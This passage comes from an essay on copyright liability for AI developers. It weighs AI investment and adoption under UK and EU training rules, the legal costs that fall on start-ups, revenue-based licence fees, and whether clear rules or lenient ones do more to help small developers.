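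Even if the estimate is right, it describes investment, not use. A British firm can buy access to a model trained in California. Although Britain has a stricter rule on training, research cited by ONS found that about 36 per cent of British workers were using AI at work in early 2026, more than in France, Germany or Italy, which all have the EU's commercial exception.

CEPA, a think tank, blames the EU's copyright opt-outs for part of the gap in private AI investment between the United States and Europe. In 2024, this investment was more than €101 billion in the United States and €18 billion in Europe. The Next Web's *Why EU business AI adoption is rising and still not catching up* argues that scarce capital and skills explain more of Europe's weakness, since European technology companies have been small for twenty years. They were therefore small before the opt-out existed. The United States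 has also attracted most of the money despite its many copyright suits against AI companies, so investors seem willing to accept considerable copyright risk when they expect large profits.

### Costs that close a small company

ROSS Intelligence shut its legal search service in 2021, four years before any court found that it had infringed copyright. Brinsa notes that ROSS blamed the cost of defending against Thomson Reuters's lawsuit, so it would probably have closed even if it had not infringed.

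In September 2025, within weeks of agreeing to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books, Anthropic announced that it had raised $13 billion from investors. It also said its revenue had reached a rate of more than $5 billion a year, up from about $1 billion at the start of the year. The settlement, the largest copyright settlement in American history, was equal to less than four months' revenue at that rate.

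Legal costs don't shrink in proportion to the size of the defendant. A $5 million defence equals 0.1 per cent of annual revenue for a company that brings in $5 billion a year, but all of it for one that brings in $5 million. Customers may also favour developers with more money. A hospital, for example, has a reason to prefer a chatbot from a developer that can afford to defend the hospital against copyright claims, even if a start-up's chatbot is better.

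But damages can also do too little to deter a small company, because it can't pay out more than it is worth. Some people with claims against Character.AI may not be paid in full after its bankruptcy for this reason. Compulsory insurance would help with unpaid damages, but it would add to a start-up's fixed costs, and legal costs can already ruin a small company that has done nothing wrong.

The burden of copyright licences on start-ups depends heavily on how the fee is calculated. Allied for Startups' *AFS' Position on the Directive on Copyright in the Digital Single Market* opposes mandatory licences because they would cost start-ups disproportionately. This is a good objection to a flat fee per work, since a small developer needs nearly as many books as a large one, but a much weaker one to a fee set as a share of revenue. At a hypothetical rate of 0.5 per cent, a start-up with sales of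 $100,000 would owe $500.

### Clear rules or lenient ones?

A company can plan around a strict rule if it knows what the rule will cost. Suppose this time that the chatbot that would earn $10 million a year injures nobody but was trained on textbooks. If the law clearly requires licences costing $4 million a year, the company buys them and earns $6 million. If the law is unclear, and the company has an even chance of owing nothing or $30 million, its average cost is $15 million and it stays out of the market, even though the unclear law might turn out to be the more lenient one. A clear rule would also keep the company out if it cost more than the chatbot would earn, for example $12 million a year.

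Firms in the DSIT survey wanted clearer regulation and industry standards, along with funding and training. DRCF's *What the UK Told Us About AI Adoption and Digital Regulation*, from a forum of British regulators, describes lawyers' complaints about the "formidable investment" needed to interpret guidance and draft contracts while the case law is still changing. A firm of ten people can't spread that investment over thousands of employees as a large bank can.

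The largest developers trained on copyrighted works for years before any court had ruled on whether they could, presumably because waiting would have cost them more than losing a lawsuit. A lenient rule would be worth a great deal of money to them but probably wouldn't change what they release very much. Clearer rules would probably do more for small developers and for businesses deciding whether to use somebody else's model.

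The studies of other industries can't show whether clearer or lighter liability matters more, because the American laws on old aircraft and implant materials made liability both clearer and lighter. The device study shows that leniency can depend on regulation. After the Supreme Court decided *Riegel v. Medtronic* in 2008, there were fewer lawsuits over devices that had passed the strictest federal review. The ruling barred many patients' claims, but a regulator had at least examined the devices before anyone implanted them, whereas most chatbots reach the public without such a review.
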